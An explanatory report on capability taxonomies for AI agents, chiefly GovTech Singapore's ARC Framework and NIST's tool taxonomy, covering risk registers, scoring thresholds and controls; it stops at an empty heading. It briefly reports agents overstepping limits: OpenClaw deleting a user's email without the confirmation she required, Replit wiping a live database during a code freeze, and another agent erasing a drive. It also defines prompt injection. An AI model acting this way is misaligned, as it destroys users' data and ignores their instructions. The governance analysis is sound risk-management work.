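# Capability taxonomies for AI systems: sorting systems by what they can do in order to map their risks

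## What a capability taxonomy is and why organisations use one

A capability taxonomy sorts the actions that artificial intelligence (AI) systems can carry out into broad categories and narrower subcategories. These actions include searching the web, sending messages, making payments and running code. An organisation can use the taxonomy to describe all its AI systems in the same terms, then work out which risks each system brings and which safeguards it needs. The fullest published example is the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework from GovTech Singapore, the agency that builds digital services for the Singapore government.

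Organisations need such a list largely because they use AI in so many ways. In 2025, 41 US federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, five times the 2023 total, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services alone had 447 and NASA had 425, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*. Some of these uses summarise text, while others help to process benefits or support police work, so they need very different levels of care. The agencies marked 445 uses, about one in eight, as "high-impact", a label that requires them to give details of testing, monitoring and appeals. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of that information.

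Systems that take actions make the backlog worse because they change often. A review from March is a poor guide to a system that gained the ability to make payments in April. GovTech Singapore's *Introducing the ARC Framework* argues that an organisation can study one system in depth, but cannot repeat the study for every deployment, configuration change and new capability. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, the paper that introduced the framework, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) call custom assessments "unsustainable in the long run". They propose that developers instead list what their system can do on a simple form or checklist, which a central team then checks. Each capability on the form is linked to risks that the organisation has already studied, so the team can keep its time for the systems with the longest or most worrying lists.

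All this rests on an assumption, namely that what a system can do is a good guide to the harm it may cause.

### The parts of an AI system

Suppose that a company gives its staff an assistant that manages email. The assistant is built around a *model*, a computer program that turns inputs into outputs. The model can summarise a customer's message or draft a reply, but something else has to send the reply. The *system* is the model together with everything that makes it usable, including the window where staff type requests, the filters that block certain outputs, and the connection to the mailbox. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. It matters for sorting systems by what they can do because one model can be part of many systems, and one of them may send replies while another only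 drafts them.

A *tool* is a function or service that a model can call to read from or act on something outside itself. The email assistant might have one tool to search the mailbox, one to send a message and one to delete a message. To use a tool, the model writes a short structured request with the tool's name and the details, such as which supplier's emails to search for. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then produces either another request or an answer for the user.

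*Permissions* determine what a tool may do and which data it may use. For example, a mail server may give an assistant access to one person's messages or to the whole company's, and if the server blocks deletions, the assistant's delete tool is useless. Tools and permissions together determine the system's *action-space*, the range of actions it can take. The term comes from the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) publishes for organisations that deploy agentic systems. The framework distinguishes action-space from *autonomy*, which is how far a system decides and acts without human direction or approval. An assistant that needs a person's approval for each deletion has less autonomy than one that doesn't, even if both can delete the same mail.

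An *AI agent*, or agentic system, plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal, though experts disagree about exactly which systems qualify. If a user tells the email assistant to clear out old newsletters, it might search for them, decide which messages count, delete those, and search again for any it missed.

Many agents now get their tools through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and services. Under the MCP specification, a server offers tools, and a host, the application that contains the model, connects to it. A mail provider can therefore publish one server that any compatible assistant can use. The specification requires hosts to get the user's explicit consent before they invoke a tool, but it states that the protocol cannot enforce this.

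MCP's convenience also makes risks harder to track, because a user can add a server at any time and immediately expand the actions available to the assistant. The standard lets a server label its tools to indicate whether each one changes anything, whether the change is destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with an open world of external entities (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A tool without labels is treated as potentially destructive by default. But the labels are only hints, and a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes the user's files. They are therefore far more useful to a company that runs its own servers than to someone who has installed a stranger's.

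### Two meanings of "capability"

People who write about AI use the word "capability" for two things that can differ in practice. One is what a system is in a position to do. Khoo and colleagues define capabilities as the actions that a system can autonomously execute with the tools and resources it has. By this definition, a system must both have the tools for an action and be able to carry it out with them. GovTech Singapore gives the example of an agent that has access to a terminal, the window where programmers type commands, but no permission to execute commands. That agent lacks the capability to run code, however well its model writes it.

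The other meaning is how well a model performs, which researchers usually measure with *benchmarks*, standardised sets of test tasks. Many sources combine the two meanings. In the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) define capabilities as the tasks or functions that something can perform "and how competently it can perform them". European law mostly uses the term to mean performance. The EU AI Act's *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models* lists "model capabilities", autonomy and access to tools as separate factors in risk, which would make little sense if the first term already covered the other two. The EU's code of practice for such models uses additional terms. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must consider a model's "propensities", such as a tendency to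 make things up, and its "affordances" as well as its capabilities. Khoo and colleagues also use "affordances", for the properties of a system's surroundings that make an action possible.

From here on, *capability* means an action a system can carry out by itself because it has both the ability and the tool or permission it needs. *Tested ability* means how well a model does on tests of a kind of task.

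Ranking AI systems by capability can reverse the order given by tested ability. Suppose a company has two systems. The first is a chat window with no tools, running on one of the strongest models available. It solves hard problems in mathematics and programming, and produces only text on a screen. The second runs on a small, cheap model that scores poorly on most tests. It reads supplier invoices and pays them from the company's account, up to a limit, without asking anyone. The chat window ranks first by tested ability, but the invoice payer ranks first by capability, because a forged invoice can cost the company money before any employee has seen it, while a wrong answer in the chat window has no effect until a person acts on it.

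Neither ranking is right for every risk. The strong model may have knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, and having a payment tool hardly affects that danger. In the invoice payer, low tested ability adds to the risk, because a weak model is easier to fool. The two measures are also not fully independent. Casper and colleagues point out that test results may depend substantially on the tools, memory and surrounding software that a model has during the test, and they cite consistent gaps between agents' benchmark results and what agents do reliably in real work. A test score therefore partly reflects the capabilities the system had during the test. Recording a capability on a form doesn't show how well the system uses it.

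### What makes a taxonomy hierarchical

A taxonomy arranges capabilities in levels, with each narrow class inside a broader one, because a plain list would soon become unmanageable. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an example in August 2025, after a workshop with about 140 experts. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* sorts the tools of AI agents by the actions those tools make possible. Its top level has three purposes: perception, reasoning and action. Action includes types such as running code, computer use, software extensions and physical extensions, each with its own examples. A calendar connection is a software extension, and a robotic arm is a physical one. The ARC Framework also has three broad categories, cognitive, interaction and operational capabilities, each containing narrower capabilities.

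An organisation can attach a general rule to a broad class (log every action that changes something) and a specific rule to a narrower class within it (run code only in a sealed-off environment). Both rules then apply to any system in the narrower class. Rules for classes also stay current longer than rules for individual products, because a new product usually fits an existing class. GovTech Singapore mentions four competing web search services that all enable the same action, and one connection to the code-hosting site GitHub that enables several different actions.

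A system's *capability profile* is the set of capabilities it has. The email assistant's profile might consist of conversing with users, searching stored messages, sending messages and deleting messages. NIST also sees a use for such descriptions outside the organisation. A company that sells an agent could use the shared terms to tell customers what the agent can do, and outside researchers could use them when reporting flaws.

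### From actions to risks

Bengio and colleagues and IMDA both define *risk* as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, so a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can each deserve attention. The ARC Framework distinguishes between failure modes and hazards. A *failure mode* is how the system goes wrong, whether the agent itself errs, an outsider manipulates it, or one of its tools breaks down. A *hazard* is the kind of harm that follows, such as a leak of personal data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead uses "hazard" for any event or activity that could cause harm. A *control* is a safeguard that makes a failure less likely or less damaging, and *residual risk* is what remains once the controls are in place.

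A case from February 2026 illustrates these terms. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected her inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that handles email, calendars and similar chores, and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting her messages without asking. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. She had first tried the agent on a small test inbox. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, in which software condenses a long working record to fit the model's input. Both accounts rely on Yue's own report and leave unclear how much mail she lost.

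The capability here was deleting messages, the failure mode was an agent that dropped an instruction, and the hazard was loss of data. The control was an instruction to ask first, but it was in the text that the software condensed, so the same step caused the failure and removed the control. IMDA has since advised organisations that use OpenClaw to enforce human approval through the system where they can, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. For the email assistant, the mail server could refuse every deletion until the user clicks a button, which would make a mistake less likely. The server could also keep deleted messages for thirty days, which would reduce the damage from a mistake. Some residual risk would remain even with both measures, because people who approve deletions all day tend to stop reading them and may not notice a missing message until the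 thirty days have passed.

This reasoning applies to almost any agent that can delete data, not just OpenClaw. An organisation can therefore work through it once, record the conclusions beside that capability in its taxonomy, and share them with each developer whose system has it.

### Other ways to sort, and what is in dispute

Enabled action is only one basis for sorting AI systems; the workshop behind the NIST taxonomy came up with seven for tools alone. Four matter most for whole systems:

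- Sorting by enabled action places the email assistant according to what it can do, such as read, send or delete.
- Sorting by autonomy places it according to how much it does before a person has to approve, on a scale that for IMDA runs from approval of every action to an occasional audit afterwards.
- Sorting by use places it according to its purpose and the people it affects, as US agencies do when they mark a use as high-impact because the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision.
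- Sorting by tested ability places the underlying model according to its results on tests, as leading AI developers do when they commit themselves to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set threshold.

Capability taxonomies themselves are young, and four questions about them remain open:

- Does a system have to pass some threshold before it counts as "agentic", or do simple chatbots belong on the same list?
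- Do risks come from single capabilities, or from combinations of them?
- Can a list drawn up for software take in new abilities, such as the control of robots and other hardware?
- Do different people who classify the same system reach the same result, and do the classes predict which systems cause harm?

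## Sorting systems by the actions they can take

Two accidents that GovTech Singapore cites show why an organisation might sort its AI systems by the actions they can take. A coding assistant from Replit reportedly wiped a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. An agent in Antigravity, a programming tool from Google, reportedly deleted a developer's entire D: drive while clearing temporary files. The products came from different companies, but both agents deleted data they should have left alone. A company that sorts its systems by action can apply the lesson from one such accident to every system that can delete data, rather than only to products from the same supplier.

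The usual alternatives require more work from developers. In threat modelling, a method from cybersecurity, a developer maps the system's architecture and works out how someone could attack each part. GovTech Singapore's *Why the ARC Framework?* calls this onerous for developers without security training, because they have to consider every possible risk for every component. Benchmarks can leave out risks specific to an application. AgentHarm, for example, tests whether an agent will carry out harmful requests such as fraud, but the team behind a travel assistant can't learn from its score what could go wrong with their bookings. Tests of individual tools also miss failures with other causes, such as a bad plan.

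Most developers can say whether their system sends email or runs code. A taxonomy that links such actions to risks gives them a starting point, though they still have to think about their own system.

### Where the ARC Framework came from

The Responsible AI team at GovTech Singapore released the framework as a website in July 2025. The *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* credits Singapore's digital ministry and Cyber Security Agency with feedback and contributions. Khoo and colleagues followed with their paper in December 2025, which appeared in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026.

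The framework draws on two older ideas. One is the *affordance*, a property of a system's surroundings that makes an action possible. Khoo and colleagues take this idea from a 1991 paper by William Gaver on the design of technology. They treat a system's components and design as affordances, and what the system can do with them as its capabilities. In an email assistant, the connection to the mailbox is an affordance and deleting a message is a capability.

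The other idea comes from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. GovTech Singapore's *About the ARC Framework* names his capability approach as a partial inspiration. Sen argued that we should judge how well off people are by what they can do and be, not just by what they own. A bicycle is little use to someone who can't ride it. Likewise, a tool is little use to an AI system that can't operate it. The comparison is limited because Sen wanted people to have more capabilities, while a risk team would often like its systems to have fewer.

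Singapore's national guidance on agents also draws on the framework. IMDA adapted its diagram of an agent's components partly from ARC, lists ARC among its resources on risk, and refers organisations to it for a fuller set of controls. The minister Josephine Teo also cited GovTech's work among Singapore's efforts to build trust in agents, according to Computer Weekly's *Singapore unveils efforts to govern agentic AI prepare for post quantum era*. But IMDA describes agents by their action-space and autonomy rather than by ARC's list of capabilities, so an organisation can follow the national guidance without using the taxonomy.

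### The twelve capabilities

ARC describes an agentic system by its components, its design and its capabilities. The components are the model, instructions, tools and memory. The design covers how agents work together, what each may access, and what the system records. All agentic systems have components and a design, so capabilities are the main way to tell one system from another.

GovTech Singapore's *Elements of agentic systems* defines twelve capabilities in three categories. Cognitive capabilities cover planning and choosing, interaction capabilities cover exchanges with people and other systems, and operational capabilities cover work inside the system's operating environment. The examples below come mostly from an earlier version of the list, *Capabilities*.

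| Category | Capability | What the system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Planning and goal management | Turn a broad instruction into ordered steps, follow progress and adjust the plan | Organises a meeting, and finds a new time when someone drops out |
| Cognitive | Agent delegation | Give parts of a task to other agents and coordinate their work | Has one agent collect market data, another analyse it and a third draft the report |
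| Cognitive | Tool use | Decide when a step needs a tool, choose a suitable one and combine several | Uses text recognition for a scanned page and a text reader for a digital PDF |
| Interaction | Multimodal understanding and generation | Converse with people, and interpret or produce images, audio and video | Reads a trend from a chart in an uploaded image |
| Interaction | Official communication | Send messages that formally represent the organisation to outsiders, with no human review first | Answers simple queries from customers |
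| Interaction | Business transactions | Make payments, purchases, bookings or other binding commitments within set limits | Pays a supplier's recurring invoices |
| Interaction | Internet and search access | Search the web, open pages and extract information | Gathers recent market news from financial sites |
| Interaction | Computer use | Operate a screen through the mouse and keyboard | Fills in online forms |
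| Interaction | Other programmatic interfaces | Exchange data with other software, or trigger actions in it, without using a screen | Fetches a list of reported bugs from GitHub |
| Operational | Code execution | Write, run and debug programs | Writes and runs a script to analyse a dataset |
| Operational | File and data management | Create, read, change, organise and query files and databases | Merges documents or queries a database |
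| Operational | System management | Change settings, computing resources and access rights | Gives a slow process more memory |

Some of these classes describe what a system does, and others describe how it does it. An agent that books a hotel room by clicking through the hotel's website falls under "business transactions", "computer use", and "internet and search access". If it sends the booking request directly to the hotel's software, "other programmatic interfaces" replaces "computer use", though the company owes the hotel the same amount. Recording both the action and the method makes some sense, because an agent that clicks buttons can click the wrong one, but it means that two systems with the same job can have quite different capability profiles.

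Unlike most capabilities on the list, official communication is defined partly by the absence of human review. An email assistant that sends replies to customers by itself has this capability, but an assistant with the same tools doesn't if a person must approve each reply. To complete the list, a developer therefore has to know which tools the system has and also who approves its actions, which is a question about autonomy.

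The boundaries of official communication are also unclear. GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* says that a system which autonomously emails other users would "clearly" belong there. But the current definition covers only messages that formally and legally represent an organisation to external parties, which excludes an automatic meeting reminder to a colleague. A developer who followed the definition would probably put the reminder under other programmatic interfaces, while one who followed the email example would put it under official communication.

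### Two rules for completing the list

An action counts as a capability only if the system has the tool or resource for it. This rule stops an organisation from spending time on actions that its system can't take.

The rule should also make developers record actions that they never intended. GovTech Singapore suggests that developers list the functions their system performs and compare these with the taxonomy. This works well for a system with a few narrow tools but badly for computer use because, as IMDA points out, an agent with a computer and browser can take any action that a person can take with them. Suppose a company installs such an agent to fill in expense forms on a machine that is already logged in to the company's bank. If the agent can use the bank's website, it can also make payments, so it has the business transactions capability. A developer who lists only the agent's intended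 function would miss this capability. It would be safer to start with what the system's permissions allow and then remove whatever it doesn't need.

A system has every capability that any of its agents has. GovTech Singapore gives the example of a fact-checking system made up of six agents. One plans the work, one breaks statements into separate claims, and one decides which claims need checking. Another searches the web, another searches an internal knowledge base, and the last weighs the evidence and gives a verdict. The whole system has internet and search access, even though only one agent goes online.

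This makes sense because the agents pass their results to one another. If the web searcher finds a page with false or malicious text, that text can reach the agent that gives the verdict, even though that agent never opened the page. A developer also can't shorten a system's list by splitting one agent into six.

The drawback is that the list no longer reflects good design. IMDA notes that a company using several agents can define each one's tools and permissions separately. Suppose two systems can both read the web and edit customer records. One uses a single agent for both jobs. The other uses a separate agent to read the web, gives it no access to the records, and has software check everything it passes on. The second is probably safer, but both have the same capability profile. ARC covers the difference in its part on design, under roles and access controls, so a reviewer needs to read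 the capability and design parts together.

### How well the reasons hold up

Khoo and colleagues give three main reasons for sorting by capability. The first is that tools are too numerous and change too quickly for an organisation to govern them one by one. This argument is convincing for web search, where one set of rules can cover all the competing services.

The taxonomy is less convincing for tools that do many things, such as the GitHub connection, because it doesn't separate their actions well. Fetching information from GitHub and pushing code to it both fall under "other programmatic interfaces". Similarly, "file and data management" covers both reading a file and changing it. The fact-checking system can only read its knowledge base, but the taxonomy still links its capabilities to the risk of overwriting or deleting data. GovTech Singapore's assessors had to dismiss that risk by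 hand, giving it the lowest score for both impact and likelihood.

People who use the framework still have to check that each tool is what it appears to be. The framework's list of risks for all agentic systems includes rogue tools that imitate legitimate ones and hide malicious code. Capabilities are a good way to decide which general rules apply to a tool. But two search services may enable the same action, and if one of them is a fake, the rules for web search won't be enough.

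Khoo and colleagues also argue that an organisation can use capabilities to match its scrutiny to the risk. They write that systems with more capabilities are "inherently riskier", particularly if those capabilities have a significant impact. The impact matters more than the number of capabilities. For example, a research assistant that plans its work, delegates to other agents, chooses its tools, searches the web and converses with its user has five capabilities but only produces a report. An agent that reads invoices and pays them might have only two, but it can quickly lose the company's money. Reviewers who only counted capabilities would scrutinise the research assistant more, even though the payment agent can do more harm. The taxonomy doesn't weight the capabilities, so reviewers have to judge their impact from the risks attached to each one and the setting in which the system works.

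In *ARCvisor*, the framework's designers describe a web tool for applying it (Foo, Khoo and Lee, 2025). A user fills in a form or links to the system's code, and a language model suggests which capabilities the system has. Another model then scores the associated risks, and the user checks and corrects the results. In a small pilot within their organisation, staff from governance and engineering teams rated the tool an average of 4.8 out of 5 for usability and 4.4 for accuracy. All of them agreed that using it took less than half as long as a manual assessment.

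The pilot's results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence for sorting by capability. Participants estimated the time savings in a survey, and the pilot didn't compare capabilities with any other way of sorting. Language models did much of the work, so they might have saved as much time with a different taxonomy. Foo and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and report that the tool missed one capability of a participant's system. Such an omission can matter a lot because the assessment then leaves out every risk attached to that capability.

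The last of the three reasons is that ordinary people understand actions more easily than technical abstractions. This is surely right for some of the list, such as making payments, which a finance manager would understand. The same manager would need help with the part of the form on other programmatic interfaces, which GovTech Singapore explains in terms of REST and GraphQL, technical conventions for requesting data from software. Everyone in the ARCvisor pilot found its workflow clear, but they came from governance and engineering teams, so the result is weak evidence about people outside those teams.

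Despite these weaknesses, an imperfect list of actions that developers can complete is more useful to many organisations than a thorough threat model that they avoid or have no time to write. The argument is strongest for actions with obvious consequences, such as payments and official messages, and weakest for the broad technical classes that mix harmless actions with dangerous ones.

### Do planning and tool choice belong on the list?

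Many of the capabilities have an obvious tool or resource that enables them. An interpreter lets a system run code, and file access lets it edit documents. The cognitive capabilities are harder to match to a tool or resource.

Agent delegation fits if we count the other agents as the resource. IMDA notes that one agent can call another in the same way that it calls a tool. The capability called tool use also fits, with a set of tools as the resource, though the name is misleading because the capability is choosing among tools. Khoo and colleagues credit their hypothetical coding agent with tool use because it can decide which of several tools to use. They don't credit their hypothetical research agent, even though it relies on web search for all its work, because search is its only tool.

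Planning has no obvious partner of this kind. A model can produce a plan without tools, so the only resource it needs is the model itself. But Khoo and colleagues class the model as a component, and treat components as affordances. IMDA goes further and lists planning and reasoning among the components of an agent. Singapore's two frameworks therefore differ on whether planning is something an agent does or one of its components. Conversation raises the same difficulty, since it needs little more than a model and a way to enter text.

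The planning entry would be more useful if we applied its whole definition, which GovTech Singapore says includes monitoring whether the plan is working and adjusting it when circumstances change. A model in a chat window can write a ten-step plan for moving house, but it won't find out whether the van arrived unless the user tells it. To follow progress by itself, it needs software that runs it repeatedly and gives it the results of each step. If we count that software as the enabling resource, then some systems can plan and others can't, and a developer can check which by looking at how the system works. This goes beyond GovTech Singapore's wording but fits its definition.

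A harder problem is that the definitions of cognitive capabilities refer to quality. Tool use, for example, means choosing the *best* tool for a task. Read literally, this excludes an agent that can choose among ten tools but often picks the wrong one, yet that agent needs more supervision than one that chooses well. The definition brings tested ability into a list that was supposed to cover enabled actions. A developer could avoid this by treating the cognitive entries as yes-or-no questions about discretion, such as whether the system may set its own steps, choose its own tools, or hand work to other agents. The quality of the choices can be measured separately.

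Without the cognitive category, the list would be tidier but would miss some real dangers. An agent with a working calendar tool and permission to use it can still cancel every meeting of the day because it misunderstood its instructions. The fault is in the agent's plan, and a taxonomy made up only of tools and permissions would have no obvious place to record it.

### CAISI's taxonomy of tools

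The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, largely avoids the difficulty over planning because it sorts tools instead of systems. Its three purposes, perception, reasoning and action, contain eleven types of tool:

- Perception has a single type, sensors. These include internal databases, web search, voice, screens and ways to observe the physical world.
- Reasoning has three types. Planning tools break down tasks or find paths, analysis tools include calculators and simulations, and resource management covers memory.
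- Action has seven types: authentication, computer use, running code, software extensions, physical extensions, human interaction and agent interaction. Authentication includes logins and digital wallets, and human interaction includes phone calls.

The taxonomy counts reasoning only when the model has help from something beyond its ordinary processing. A separate path-finding program counts as a planning tool, but a plan the model works out by itself is not included. This makes CAISI's definition more consistent than ARC's, though CAISI's leaves out the agent that misunderstands its instructions and cancels the meetings.

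The seven approaches that came out of the workshop behind this taxonomy, held in January 2025, would lead a company to ask different questions about, say, a tool that pays invoices:

- Functionality: what action does the tool enable?
- Access patterns: can it reach outside resources, and can it change anything?
- Risk: how bad could a mistaken payment be, and can anyone reverse it?
- Reliability: does the model use the tool consistently, and does the tool itself work?
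- Modality: does the model operate it through text, robot commands or something else?
- Monitoring: what records does it leave of each payment?
- Autonomy: can the agent pay without asking anyone?

CAISI notes that several of these depend on more than the tool. For example, the harm from a mistaken payment depends on where the company uses the agent and how much money is in the account, and the company's setup determines whether the agent can pay without asking. Functionality is easier to judge from the tool alone, so it is a sensible place to start, and CAISI describes its functional taxonomy as a baseline that others can expand. The participants didn't settle on one taxonomy. Some suggested combining several, and CAISI published a second one based on what a tool may change and how far the agent can trust its surroundings.

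### Five tools in both schemes

The five tools below, all taken from CAISI's examples, show the differences. The ARC column applies GovTech Singapore's definitions to the way an agent would normally use each tool.

| Tool | ARC Framework | CAISI taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Code interpreter | Operational: code execution | Action: running code |
| Web search | Interaction: internet and search access | Perception: sensors |
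| Internal database, for looking up records | Operational: file and data management | Perception: sensors |
| Digital wallet, for making payments | Interaction: business transactions | Action: authentication |
| Sub-agent that takes on part of a task | Cognitive: agent delegation | Action: agent interaction |

The schemes agree on little besides the code interpreter. ARC separates web search from the internal database because web search deals with the outside world and the database with the organisation's own data. CAISI groups them because both bring information to the model. ARC treats using a sub-agent as cognitive, since the system has to decide what to delegate. CAISI treats it as an action, perhaps because a sub-agent can itself affect the outside world.

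Each grouping makes some rules easy to write and others awkward. Suppose a company wants to log everything its agents change. With CAISI's taxonomy, it can attach the rule to the action category, which leaves out searches and lookups. ARC has no matching category, because its interaction category includes both web searches and payments, and its operational category includes both reading and deleting files. If the company wants its finance department to set a limit on every agent that can spend money, it can attach that rule to ARC's business transactions. CAISI's nearest type is authentication, which groups wallets with logins and CAPTCHAs that finance has no reason to limit.

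ARC also distinguishes between different uses of the same tool. An agent might use an email tool both to remind a colleague about lunch and to write to a regulator on the company's behalf. A taxonomy of tools would have one entry for both uses, but ARC has a separate class for official communication because a message to a regulator can create legal obligations.

This makes ARC the better starting point for an organisation that wants to know what its systems could commit it to, but it should also borrow CAISI's distinction between perceiving and acting. It could add a column to the ARC form for developers to mark whether the system only reads or can also make changes. The fact-checking system and an agent that edits customer records would both still be listed as having file and data management, but a reviewer could see at once that only the agent can destroy anything.

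## From a list of capabilities to a list of risks: a chatbot, a research agent and a coding assistant

Once a developer has listed what a system can do, they work out what could go wrong. Under the ARC Framework, the developer looks up each capability in a *risk register*, an organisation's list of risks, each linked to its source and to safeguards. The developer also adds the *baseline risks*, which every agentic system has because of its components and design. They then score each risk, drop the minor ones, choose controls for the rest, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

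### What the register contains

GovTech Singapore's *Interactive Risk Register* has 46 risks and 88 controls. Khoo and colleagues also printed a register of 46 risks in the appendices to their paper. Its risks come from these sources:

| Source | Number of risks | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Model 3, tools 4, instructions 2, memory 2 | 11 |
| Design | Architecture 3, roles and access controls 2, monitoring 2 | 7 |
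| Cognitive capabilities | Planning 2, agent delegation 2, tool use 1 | 5 |
| Interaction capabilities | Multimodal understanding and generation 6, official communication 2, business transactions 2, internet and search access 2, computer use 2, other programmatic interfaces 1 | 15 |
| Operational capabilities | Code execution 2, file and data management 4, system management 2 | 8 |

The 18 risks from components and design are the *baseline risks*, which every assessment includes regardless of which capabilities the developer ticks. The other 28 are *capability-specific risks*, which apply only to systems with a given capability.

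In GovTech Singapore's *Risks of agentic systems*, each risk combines a source, a hazard and one of three failure modes (agent error, outside manipulation or tool breakdown). If a company is writing an entry about web search, the source is internet and search access. If the failure mode is outside manipulation, the risk might be *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The hazard could be almost anything, from a data leak to misinformation. If the failure mode is agent error, the risk might instead be that the agent trusts an unreliable website.

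Four components, three parts of the design and twelve capabilities make 19 sources of risk, which can be paired with three failure modes in 57 ways. Some pairs make no sense; for example, Khoo and colleagues point out that a set of instructions can't suffer a tool malfunction. They suggest that organisations keep only risks supported by research or industry cases. That stops the register from filling up with speculation, but it also means that a new kind of failure usually has to happen, at least in a laboratory, before organisations add it.

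The entries are general, so an organisation is supposed to rewrite them for its own circumstances. GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams* gives the example of exposing personal information from a database. A Singapore healthcare provider would rewrite this risk as the exposure of patient records, with possible criminal liability and a duty to notify the regulator within three days. A developer can score the specific version much more easily than the general one.

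### Scores and thresholds

The developer gives each risk a score from 1 to 5 for impact and another for likelihood. GovTech Singapore's guide for governance teams defines the scores roughly as follows, and tells organisations to adjust them:

| Score | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Loss above $1 million, or major irreversible harm to people | Almost certain; happens regularly in similar systems |
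| 4 | Loss of $100,000 to $1 million, or some reversible harm to people | Likely; seen in comparable systems |
| 3 | Loss of $10,000 to $100,000, or minor harm such as stress | Possible under specific but achievable conditions |
| 2 | Loss below $10,000 and no harm to people | Unlikely; needs insider knowledge or unusual access |
| 1 | Little or no consequence | Rare; needs an improbable combination of factors |

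The *relevance threshold* is the minimum score at which the organisation must deal with a risk. GovTech Singapore has published two ways of applying it. In its example of a fact-checking system, the developers multiply the two scores and keep any risk with a product above 9. Khoo and colleagues instead set a separate minimum for impact and for likelihood. A minimum of 3 on each looks like the same rule, since 3 times 3 is 9, but the results differ:

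| Impact and likelihood | Product | Product above 9 | At least 3 on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 2 | 10 | Keep | Drop |
| 2 and 5 | 10 | Keep | Drop |
| 3 and 3 | 9 | Drop | Keep |

Of the 25 possible pairs of scores, multiplication keeps ten and the separate minimums keep nine. The rules give different results only for these three pairs. The most worrying is 5 and 2, an unlikely event that would cost more than $1 million or do someone permanent harm. A company using separate minimums would drop that risk from the assessment and need no control for it.

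Multiplying the scores is also a problem, because they are ranks rather than amounts. Each step up the middle of the impact scale means about ten times as much money, but going from 3 to 4 raises the product by only a third. A rare catastrophe (impact 5, likelihood 1) also gets the same product as a trivial fault that happens all the time (impact 1, likelihood 5).

A better solution is to add an exception for severe risks. GovTech Singapore does this in two of its three sample thresholds:

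- The conservative threshold, meant for fields such as healthcare and finance, keeps any risk with at least 3 on both scales, plus any risk with an impact of 4 or 5.
- The moderate threshold keeps only risks with at least 3 on both.
- The aggressive threshold, meant for internal tools and young start-ups, keeps risks with an impact of at least 4 and a likelihood of at least 3, plus any risk with an impact of 5.

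Oddly, under these samples a start-up with the aggressive threshold has to deal with an unlikely catastrophe, while an online shop with the moderate one can ignore it. A company that wants the moderate threshold should probably copy the exception for impacts of 5.

### Controls and residual risk

For each risk above the threshold, the developer looks up the recommended controls. GovTech Singapore's *Controls for agentic systems* divides them into three levels. Developers must implement *cardinal* controls (level 0) without exception. They should adopt *standard* controls (level 1) or adapt them sensibly, and should consider *best practice* controls (level 2), especially for high-risk systems.

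In practice the cardinal controls are less rigid than this. One is to log all of the model's inputs and outputs for regular review, ideally in a central logging system. But the guide for governance teams suggests that a small organisation without one could write the logs to files and have its security team check them weekly. GovTech Singapore also recommends a "comply-or-explain" approach to controls in its guide for developers. This flexibility is sensible, but an organisation then needs to decide which part of a cardinal control is fixed. In the logging example, the fixed part is presumably that the logs exist and someone reads them.

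Finally, the developer assesses the residual risk. Filters trained on past attacks may miss new ones, for example, and some risks arise only when two capabilities interact. GovTech Singapore suggests asking where harm could still occur and what the controls can't do, but offers no standard template because so much depends on how the system is used. Developers therefore have the least guidance when they decide whether the system is safe enough to run. A simple remedy would be to score each risk again with the controls in place and compare the new scores with the old.

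### A plain chatbot

Suppose a company gives its staff a chatbot for drafting text and explaining spreadsheet formulas. The model has no tools, no stored memory and no access to company documents. Its only capability is conversation, which the current taxonomy includes under multimodal understanding and generation. It lacks the planning capability because it can't track a plan's progress on its own.

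The register links six risks to conversation: offensive content, unqualified advice in fields such as medicine, controversial content, disclosure of personal information, made-up facts, and copyrighted text. The 18 baseline risks bring the chatbot's total to 24. But 11 of those baseline risks don't apply, because the chatbot has no tools (four risks), interactions between agents (three), memory (two) or agent permissions (two), which leaves 13. A developer who followed GovTech Singapore's example would keep all 24 on the form and remove the irrelevant ones by giving them low scores.

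Consider the risk of made-up facts:

- **Impact: 2.** A wrong formula might waste an afternoon, but it would probably cost less than $10,000 and hurt nobody.
- **Likelihood: 5.** Khoo and colleagues give the same score to made-up facts in their research agent, because studies have repeatedly found that models invent things.
- **Relevance.** The product is 10, so the company keeps the risk if it multiplies. It drops the risk if it requires at least 3 on each scale.

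The choice of rule therefore decides whether the chatbot needs any safeguard against its most common failure. The stakes are low here, since the cardinal control is only an on-screen notice that answers may be wrong. But if a clinic offered the same chatbot to patients, a wrong dose could injure someone. The impact would rise to 4 or 5, and the clinic would have to address the risk under either rule, even though the chatbot's capabilities would be the same.

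Foo and colleagues include a similar system, a "chatbot-only" profile, in the demonstration of their assessment tool. They describe its risks as few, low-impact and low-likelihood. The impact rating is reasonable for many chatbots, but it is hard to accept that made-up facts are unlikely. Their chatbot can also read files, so it has the file and data management capability, which adds four risks from the printed register. This would bring its total to 28, the same number as the research agent below.

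### The Researcher

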